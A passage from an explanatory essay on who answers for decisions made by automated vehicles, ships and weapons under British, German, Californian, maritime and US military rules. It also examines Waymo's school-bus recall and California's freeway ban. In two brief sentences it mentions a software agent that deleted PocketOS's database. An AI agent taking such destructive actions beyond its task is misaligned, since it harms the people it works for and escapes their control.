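The verdict on the Key Largo crash came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla is still appealing. Legislators can avoid some disputes over who is responsible by naming a responsible party before anyone uses the system, usually as a condition of allowing it on the road. Britain chose the company that submits a vehicle for approval, Germany relies mainly on the vehicle's keeper, and California deals with the manufacturer. At sea and in the US armed forces, a person remains answerable even when software makes most of the choices.

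### Three roles in the British Act

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. Ministers judge safety using principles based on the standard of a careful and competent driver. A vehicle travels legally if the risk of it breaking traffic law is acceptably low. Ministers assess the vehicle for particular places and circumstances, which are similar to an operational design domain.

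This test excludes cars that need someone to watch the road. Uber's car at Tempe and the Tesla at Key Largo both needed this supervision, so the Act would have given the people in them no protection.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the test. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this entity may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership between them. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

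The entity answers for "traffic infractions". A vehicle commits one if it does anything that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, had a person been in control. The Act assumes that nobody could prove anything about this hypothetical driver's state of mind, so infractions include speeding but not offences that depend on intention.

Some authorised cars will have a user-in-charge, a person who sits where they could take control but isn't controlling the car. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, including its use of signals and lights. In other respects they still count as the driver, so being drunk in the seat remains an offence. They can also be prosecuted for switching the system on when the car is obviously dangerous, for example because its tyres are bald. The immunity has four main exceptions:

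- the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out
- the user leaves the car somewhere it may not park
- nobody has paid a toll or road charge
- the user has tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

The first exception could easily have made the user a moral crumple zone, so the Act puts conditions on the handover. The user must be able to perceive the request to take over and have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who never responds. If it doesn't, the user remains immune for what follows. A user who takes over just before a collision is also protected if the car had already created the danger, unless their own careless driving contributed.

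These conditions give the user the information and time that executive control requires, although the Act does not specify a number of seconds. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study varied widely in how long they took to take back control, so a period that suits the average user would be too short for some.

Other journeys will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must oversee them. The self-driving entity still answers for the driving, while the operator has to detect and deal with problems on the way, such as a breakdown. Using a car with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

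### Sanctions and the duty to disclose

Ministers can act against the self-driving entity after a single traffic infraction, without having to show that anyone was careless. They can order changes to prevent similar infractions, impose a financial penalty, or require redress for loss, damage, "inconvenience or annoyance". They can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. If the infraction resulted entirely from an operator's breach of its own duties, the operator faces the notices and penalties instead.

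A company that gives ministers false information relevant to safety, or withholds information it must provide, commits a crime unless it can prove it took all reasonable precautions. An individual convicted of this offence faces up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the basic offence are also guilty of it. Any individual the company has nominated to be responsible for the information is guilty too, unless that individual can prove they took all reasonable precautions.

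In San Francisco, Cruise met with the regulator and described a crash without mentioning that its taxi had dragged a woman. That omission could well count as giving misleading safety information. But the 14-year maximum would apply only if a second incident of the same kind followed, because the woman's injuries happened before the meeting.

Ministers can demand documents and interviews, but prosecutors generally cannot use a person's compelled answers against them, except in cases about the information offences. The Act also creates separate inspectors who investigate causes without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. Engineers are more likely to talk openly to these inspectors because they do not decide on fines.

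### Britain in late 2026

Most of this scheme is not yet operating. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and the consultation on the draft principles ran until 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the date for full implementation. Until then there is no self-driving entity to penalise, and nobody has the immunity of a user-in-charge.

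CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that insurers will meet civil claims for compensation under a separate Act of 2018. The 2018 Act covered only vehicles on an official list, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) found that the list was still empty in June.

Permits for automated taxi and bus services have been available since 15 May. The government grants them, but Transport for London must consent to those for London, and the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the power to grant them there should move entirely to Transport for London. The committee also said it had heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency, the sort of problem a licensed operator would have to handle.

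London's first paid service avoided the new permit by using cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, in which Uber and the software company Wayve began carrying passengers on 3 September. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must therefore stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout. Supervision of this kind failed at Tempe, and the same research on attention applies here.

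From 7 January 2027, companies will also be barred from using words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market cars that still need a driver in charge. This should help people know which role they are in.

### Germany's technical supervisor and keeper

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road continuously. If the vehicle can proceed only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop safely and suggest a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve or reject. The supervisor must also respond to the vehicle's warnings and contact any passengers after it has brought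 itself to a safe stop.

This is a much more realistic job than the one Uber gave Vasquez. Bainbridge thought that nobody could check a computer's decisions as it made them, and the German rules mostly don't require anyone to. Instead, a person handles one decision at a time, while the vehicle is stationary. The weakness is that the vehicle has to detect when it needs help. Cruise's taxi did not detect that it needed help before it pulled over, so a system built on the German model might have made the same mistake without contacting anyone.

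When someone is hurt, the claim is mainly against the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it for their own benefit and pays its costs. For a driverless taxi, this would normally be the operating company. German keepers have been liable without proof of fault since 1909, with force majeure as the main exception. The existing rule therefore already covered bad decisions by software. Parliament doubled the usual liability caps for automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. It also required the keeper's insurance to cover the technical supervisor.

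### Citing a driverless car in California

California law tied moving violations to a driver, so an officer who stopped a driverless car had nobody to cite, as the motoring site Wheelfront explains. Assembly Bill 1777, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024, created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and officers have been able to issue one since 1 July 2026.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out how an officer's notice reaches the department. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it with the registration papers in the car or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority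 review. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

A notice carries no fine. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the department said it would investigate each notice and decide what correction, if any, was needed. If the manufacturer can't correct the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works. Companies must report notices to the department, but it does not appear to have published a total. Its power over permits is the stronger sanction, and in November 2026 it banned Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

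### One illegal turn under three laws

Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger makes an illegal U-turn in front of a police officer, and nobody is hurt. The British column shows the position with the Act fully in force.

| | United Kingdom | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears about it | Ministers, who can make regulations requiring police to report such incidents | Probably the keeper, whom police can trace through the registration | The manufacturer, which must tell the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 for a priority case |
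| Who faces a penalty | The self-driving entity, or the operator if its own breach was the whole cause | Nobody as driver; the keeper, supervisor or manufacturer only for breaching their own duties | Nobody pays a fine; the manufacturer may have to correct the fault and could lose its permit |
| What the passenger owes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The three laws treat the passenger the same way but have little else in common. Britain could fine the company for this one turn without asking why it happened, while California could not fine it even for the hundredth such turn. Germany's rules are strongest on compensation, which nobody needs here, and they could leave the turn unpenalized if everyone had done their own job properly. There might also be little evidence, because German law requires the keeper to store data on particular occasions, such as near-accidents and interventions by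 the supervisor, and a planned turn on an empty road may not be one of them.

Vehicle standards will not remove these differences. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer will have to run a safety management system and make a documented case that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a companion text that requires simulation, track tests and road tests, then monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

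The main regulation was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and then circulated it. The draft counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, so the earliest it could be adopted is late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the rules as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. They may prevent fragmentation in how safety is proved, but each country still decides who pays a fine or compensates a victim.

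### The ship's master

The first global code for autonomous ships, adopted by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, keeps the traditional rule that the master has overall responsibility for the ship. This responsibility applies at all times, even when the master is not on board, as SWZ Maritime's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes it as a non-mandatory instrument for cargo ships. A mandatory version is planned for adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

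The code does call for some real control to go with the responsibility. CNSS's *IMO Adopts World's First Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that operators on board and on shore must both retain an ability to act. People also have more time to act with ships than with cars, since two cargo ships on a collision course can usually detect each other many minutes before they meet. But a master ashore depends on the ship's sensors and a communications link, and if the link fails, the master has neither information nor any practical ability to act.

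NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* examines an advanced draft of the code, which defines an autonomous ship as one whose equipment has been designed and proved to work without human assistance. The master would still answer for a ship that by definition doesn't need them, but the code does not automatically make the master legally liable. UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* separates the master's operational responsibility from legal liability, which the code leaves unresolved, so a national court could still find that a software supplier or the shipowner should pay.

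### The military commander

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive covers armed systems but excludes mines and cyber operations, among other things.

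The directive's wording does not require a person to approve each target, and much depends on what "appropriate" means. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to override the software. Officers could disagree about whether the crew exercised human judgement in that time or only confirmed the software's output. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clearing up such ambiguity when it reissued the directive that year.

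The directive sets stricter requirements for what happens before a weapon enters service. The weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions, so a commander should know how it generally behaves. That knowledge helps the commander decide whether to deploy it, but doesn't show whether the aircraft now on the screen is friendly. The commander has executive control over the mission but may have very little over the individual shot. This is the problem Sparrow raises about autonomous weapons, and calling the commander responsible does not solve it.

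The policy is under revision. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further and require weapons to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. That would make it clearer whom to hold to account, but it would not give officers more time or a second source of information.

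### Is it right to name one party?

Ministers most often argue that these laws provide certainty. In a statement to Parliament, the British government said the Act set out clear responsibilities "so businesses know where they stand" (Hansard, 2025). Certainty also helps the public, because a cyclist forced off the road by a driverless car does not have to work out which of several companies wrote the relevant code.

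Making the company answerable also creates better incentives. The company can correct the whole fleet, so penalizing it improves safety more than penalizing a passenger. It also holds the evidence. At Tempe, investigators could reconstruct the changing labels that Uber's system gave the pedestrian only because Uber supplied the recordings. A law that identifies who holds the logs and makes hiding them a crime gives everyone else a better chance of finding out what happened.

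Critics can reply that this separates blame from control. A self-driving entity may be penalised for a situation that no reasonable search would have found. I would not call that very unfair to a company, since it chose to seek authorisation, and a compliance order is closer to an instruction to fix something than to a moral verdict. The objection is much more serious when the named party is a person. A ship's master whose link to the ship has failed cannot prevent anything, and a company could nominate a junior compliance officer to answer for its safety information. British law limits the second danger by requiring the individual's consent and allowing a defence of reasonable precautions, though a junior employee may find it hard to refuse.

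Penalties may also be too small to change a company's behavior. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). That is about $115 a ticket, or $1,700 a day. At that rate, ending illegal parking altogether would save the company about $620,000 a year in fines, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that. The tickets did not stop the illegal parking, and Waymo received almost as many in the first six and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025, though a growing fleet may account for the higher rate.

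British law lets ministers link the maximum penalty to a company's turnover. This provides an option that California lacks, between asking for a correction and taking cars off the road. A regulator may hesitate to suspend a fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do, and a large fine would let it punish the company without putting passengers back into ordinary cars. But how well the fine deters companies depends on the maximum that ministers choose.

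Suppliers are harder to hold accountable. If a self-driving entity buys its pedestrian detector from another firm and the detector is the weak point, the entity still receives the penalty. It can demand test data and an indemnity before it buys, but a small developer may have little bargaining power over a large supplier. The Act gives ministers some access to the supplier's knowledge by letting them require the entity to produce anyone who has done paid work for it "in whatever capacity", which could include a contractor's engineers. Anyone who destroys safety information to keep it from ministers commits an offence.

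This approach would be hard to extend to the software agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Four companies contributed to that loss, and none of them had to apply for permission before the agent started work, so a regulator had no opportunity to make one of them answer for it.

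## Correcting the decision and checking the correction

A law that names the responsible party also determines who must correct the machine, but not what the correction should be or how to tell whether it worked. The methods for correcting human error and checking the correction are old, and most have a rough counterpart for machines.

| After a human error | After a machine's bad decision | Main difference |
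|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A software change, which may include retraining a learned component | Reaches every unit, including those that never met the situation |
| Discipline or a fine | A penalty for the company | Software has nothing to fear, so a penalty influences only the people behind it |
| Restricting or suspending a licence | A narrower operational design domain | Affects the whole fleet, not one driver |
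| Redesigning the task | A conventional check around the decision, or a clearer road layout | Little |
| Dismissal | Withdrawal of the system | Removes every unit at once |

Retraining a driver is slow and uncertain. The lesson may fade, and it doesn't help the company's other drivers unless they are retrained too. A software change doesn't fade and can reach thousands of cars within days, but any mistake in the change spreads just as quickly.

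### A recall for a decision

US law has no separate procedure for correcting a machine's judgement, so the road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses the recall, which dates from the 1960s. The statute covers defects in a vehicle's "performance" as well as in its components and materials. The agency can therefore treat a dangerous driving decision as a defect even when every part meets its specification. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and fix it free of charge.

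The reporting form is still designed for faulty parts. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on cars that drove past stopped school buses, gives the part number as "N/A" and uses the dates of two software releases as the production dates. Waymo entered 3,067 units, 100% of them defective. It had no dealers or owners to notify because it owns all the cars. As in its recall over the towed pickup, Waymo gave no answer in the field for the cause, but this time it explained the cause in its description of the defect. An unofficial copy of the official listing, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), files the recall under "Electrical System".

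In recalls of ordinary parts, the difficulty tends to be identifying the affected vehicles. NHTSA is also reviewing a group of recalls over loose hardware inside the battery packs of electric trucks and buses. Volvo Trucks knew what the fault was but not which vehicles had it. It first recalled 13 vehicles, then expanded the recall three times, to 174. Waymo could list every affected car from its own records, but the hard part was working out what was wrong with the decision and whether the new software had fixed it.

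A recall normally starts a repair campaign that lasts months, but Waymo had finished installing its correction on 17 November 2025, before it decided on 2 December to hold a recall. The recall was still useful because it put an explanation on the public record and committed the company to a claim that NHTSA could check later.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles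 a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that other Waymo cars had done the same.

Waymo's engineers identified a cause that month. The cars have long had a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. This was a bad decision in the strict sense, because the car had detected the bus and begun to yield, and then a rule about not blocking traffic overrode a more important one.

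The correction reverses the ranking of the two rules. Waymo approved it on 30 October and installed it in stages from 5 November. The company knew of 12 police citations related to the behaviour, and of no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. On 20 November it sent Waymo a letter listing 19 violations. Carrier Management (2025) reports that five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about its software updates. In one of those five, a car passed a school bus while a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school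 buses at least 20 times*.

Those five violations are weaker evidence against the correction than they look, because some cars were still running the old software until 17 November. The old software does not explain the later violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's own buses in December.

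The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases in detail. On 12 January an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car and one behind it.

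On this account, the car's first decision was right, and its illegal one followed a person's wrong answer. The November correction changed how the software ranked two priorities, so it was not aimed at this error. Retraining the assistants or giving them a better picture might be a suitable remedy. Waymo could also make the car stay put whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. The NTSB's information is preliminary, and the agency has not determined a probable cause. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet expects a fuller report to take one to two years.

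On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed. It opened another in October after only five owners complained that their Ford pickups' rear-view cameras still froze after a software update meant to fix them.

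*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging if complete, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. The first known case of the August fault, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, never led to a citation.

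The public counts do not account for NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the software fix. Austin had recorded 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and about five more by January, and schools in Atlanta recorded six in all. NHTSA must have counted other incidents, either from later in 2026 or from Waymo's own records. NHTSA's total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post by a writer who had read the filing.

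A majority after the correction is also compatible with a real improvement. The August fault was on the road for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, and about 35 school weeks followed before the query opened. Suppose the cars met buses at a steady rate throughout, and the correction prevented 70% of the errors. For every nine errors before it, there would be

35 × 0.3 = 10.5

errors after it, which is a majority. A growing fleet would push the number higher still. But this would be a poor result for a recall whose purpose was to make the cars stay where they were.

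### What would show that the correction worked

A regulator needs to know both how many errors the cars made and how many stopped school buses they met. Suppose that, before a correction, the cars made the error once in every 10,000 encounters. By the same arithmetic as for deaths per mile, they would need about three times as many encounters, or 30,000, without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. If they made one error, they would need about 47,000 encounters.

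Waymo has cited "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). At 5,000 a week, the cars would need six school weeks to complete the test. Waymo decided on its recall and expressed confidence in the correction only about two weeks after finishing the installation. By then it may have had good evidence from simulations, but it could not yet have had much from the road.

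Passing the test shows that the rate is lower than before, but not by how much. The test can also pass a weak correction by luck or fail a good one.

| True effect of the correction | Chance of 30,000 encounters without an error |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Prevents half the errors | 22% |
| Prevents 90% | 74% |
| Prevents 99% | 97% |

To show that the error rate had fallen tenfold, to below one in 100,000 encounters, the cars would need 300,000 encounters without an error. At the same pace, that would take 60 school weeks, which is more than a school year.

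The Austin cars still made errors in the first few weeks after the correction, so the comparison has to be between the error rates before and after it. The district counted 19 violations in roughly 13 school weeks up to 20 November, or about 1.5 a week, and five in roughly five school weeks from then until mid-January, or about one a week. If the correction had done nothing, a drop at least that large would still happen by chance about three times in ten. The early figures are therefore compatible with either no improvement or a substantial one. They also come from one city and are not adjusted for any change in the number of cars.

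NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The agency's notice of the recall query does not give this figure, so an outsider cannot do the calculation properly.

NHTSA is asking whether the defect that Waymo reported is gone, which a comparison with human drivers would not show. Waymo's cars would probably pass such a comparison easily, and its claim that they do better than people may well be true. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey by state school transport directors that put illegal passing of school buses at about 39.3 million violations.

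### New errors from a change

The school bus fault began when Waymo's engineers changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A separate feature, which had caused no known trouble of this kind, then started to send cars past stop arms. This could happen without a coding error in either the feature or the new prediction method.

Engineers guard against such side effects with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that what worked before still works. A driving company can store thousands of recorded and invented scenarios, run each new release through all of them in simulation and compare the results with those of the previous release. Suppose there are 20,000 scenarios and an update has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a new failure in any one of them. On average it will cause two, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. Testing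 only the scenario that prompted the update would almost certainly miss these failures.

The correction also has to be checked. Waymo gave its cars the feature because a car that doesn't move can block an ambulance. Engineers who program the software to wait for school buses therefore have to check that it still makes way for emergency vehicles, and that it doesn't wait forever behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm.

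Learned components make a correction harder to check. When an engineer edits a written rule, a colleague can at least search for other rules that use the same variable. Retraining a network adjusts many internal values together, so behaviour may change in scenes unrelated to the correction. A test suite contains only the situations that somebody has recorded or imagined. Any tests Waymo ran on the August release either did not include this kind of encounter with a school bus or used a simulated bus that did not provoke the error.

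Installing an update in stages, as Waymo did over 12 days, gives some further protection because a serious new fault reaches only a few cars at first. This works best for catching common faults. If a tenth of the fleet ran new software for a week and met 500 school buses, a fault that occurred once in 10,000 encounters would have only about a 5% chance of appearing.

### Keeping a fleet off the freeway

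When a correction fails, or nobody can tell whether it worked, a regulator can restrict where the machine operates. California did this to Waymo in November 2026, much as a licensing authority might bar a driver with poor eyesight from driving at night.

Waymo had already restricted its own service once, when it stopped using freeways in May 2026 after its cars drove into stretches closed for construction. It then recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June. Miller (2026) reported both steps in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* links the recall, the sixth for Waymo's fleet, to 13 incidents. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

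On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Separately, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. It cited the danger to construction workers and said the closure incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The ban covers the permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so Waymo cannot gather evidence by running empty cars on the same roads.

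Waymo pointed out that neither incident involved a collision or an injury. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, although the order applies only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had been using freeways. The voluntary pause made sense, since cars running similar software in Phoenix or Miami could be expected to make similar mistakes.

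A court usually suspends a driver's licence for a fixed period, partly as punishment, and the driver gets it back whether or not their driving has improved. The freeway ban instead lasts until Waymo provides sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. This condition is better for safety than a fixed date, but the public accounts of the order do not mention a number of encounters or an acceptable error rate. Waymo's good overall crash record is little evidence that its cars can handle these situations on freeways, because the published comparison leaves freeways out.

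Restrictions can also have side effects. The ban moves the same trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. This trade-off is probably acceptable given the company's record on those streets, and the ban protects road workers, who did not choose to share a closed lane with a robotaxi.

California can also restrict automated vehicles for much shorter periods. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a rule that lets officials exclude these vehicles from an area during an emergency. Vehicles already inside must leave, and a company whose vehicles break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended.

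### Which incidents companies have to report

Correction starts when someone finds out about the error. Under an order first issued in 2021, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and to report serious ones within five days. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The company told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). The California State Assembly counts 927 crash reports from automated vehicle companies over 12 months.

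The order covers crashes, so it does not apply when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media, and in Austin, cameras mounted on the buses to catch human drivers recorded the violations. Construction workers have no equivalent cameras. Unless a camera happens to be nearby, a regulator that relies on crash reports will therefore tend to learn of a dangerous decision only after it has hurt somebody.

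NHTSA can demand more once it has opened an investigation. In its December letter to Waymo, it asked for video, the role of remote assistants, every relevant design change since March 2020 and a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each incident. A company that doesn't answer fully risks penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. These are good questions, but NHTSA can ask them only after it learns of a problem.

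The duties are even narrower for software agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of physical harm and catastrophic risk, so the deletion of PocketOS's database would not qualify.

### Just culture

Aviation regulators have the same problem with near misses, and they deal with it partly by promising not to punish people who report them. A pilot who misreads a clearance and climbs through the wrong altitude may be the only person who knows why it happened. If pilots could lose their licence for reporting an error, they have good reason to keep quiet, and the next crew will be given the same confusing clearance.

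The compromise is called "just culture". European Union law defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports and removes the names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for a crime or an accident. It is hard to decide who should draw the line between an honest error and a negligent one. A common test is whether another person with the same training might easily have done the same thing.

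The people who work with the machine need this protection, though the machine itself does not, since it has no licence to lose and its log records its errors automatically. The remote assistant in Michigan may have answered wrongly because the image was poor or the question was badly worded, and would be more willing to say so if it did not lead to dismissal. The same applies to an engineer who suspects that last month's release has made the cars wait too little before proceeding.

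It is less clear that the company should have the same protection. The best argument for protecting it is that it sees far more than anyone else. Waymo found the conflict between its two rules in its own data, and no outsider could have done so. If every error a company finds and reports leads to a fine, its managers have a reason to look less hard. Early disclosure also helps competitors, whose cars may contain a similar conflict.

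A pilot who makes an error is usually in the aircraft, so the danger is already a strong reason to avoid another. A company's managers are not in its cars and, unlike a pilot, they gain from expanding quickly, so removing the threat of a penalty would take away more of their incentive to be careful. Existing penalties are small. Bot Mutiny puts Austin's tickets at $300 each, so even if all 24 violations had been ticketed, the total would have been $7,200.

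Secrecy further weakens the argument for immunity, because the public would gain very little from protecting a company that keeps what it learns private. Aviation's exchange of immunity for reports works because other crews can read the reports once NASA has removed the names. A driving company has commercial reasons to keep its software and error rates secret, and if NHTSA's count of school bus incidents stays confidential, competitors and school districts cannot learn much from it.

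Investigating errors should probably be kept separate from penalizing them. Employees who report honest errors should not be punished, and the NTSB should continue to investigate causes without assigning blame, with Waymo and the school district taking part, as they are in the Austin case. The company should remain liable for harm and subject to restrictions on its permits. A regulator could still reduce the penalty for an error that the company found and reported itself, if the company publishes the cause and the number of encounters needed to check the correction.
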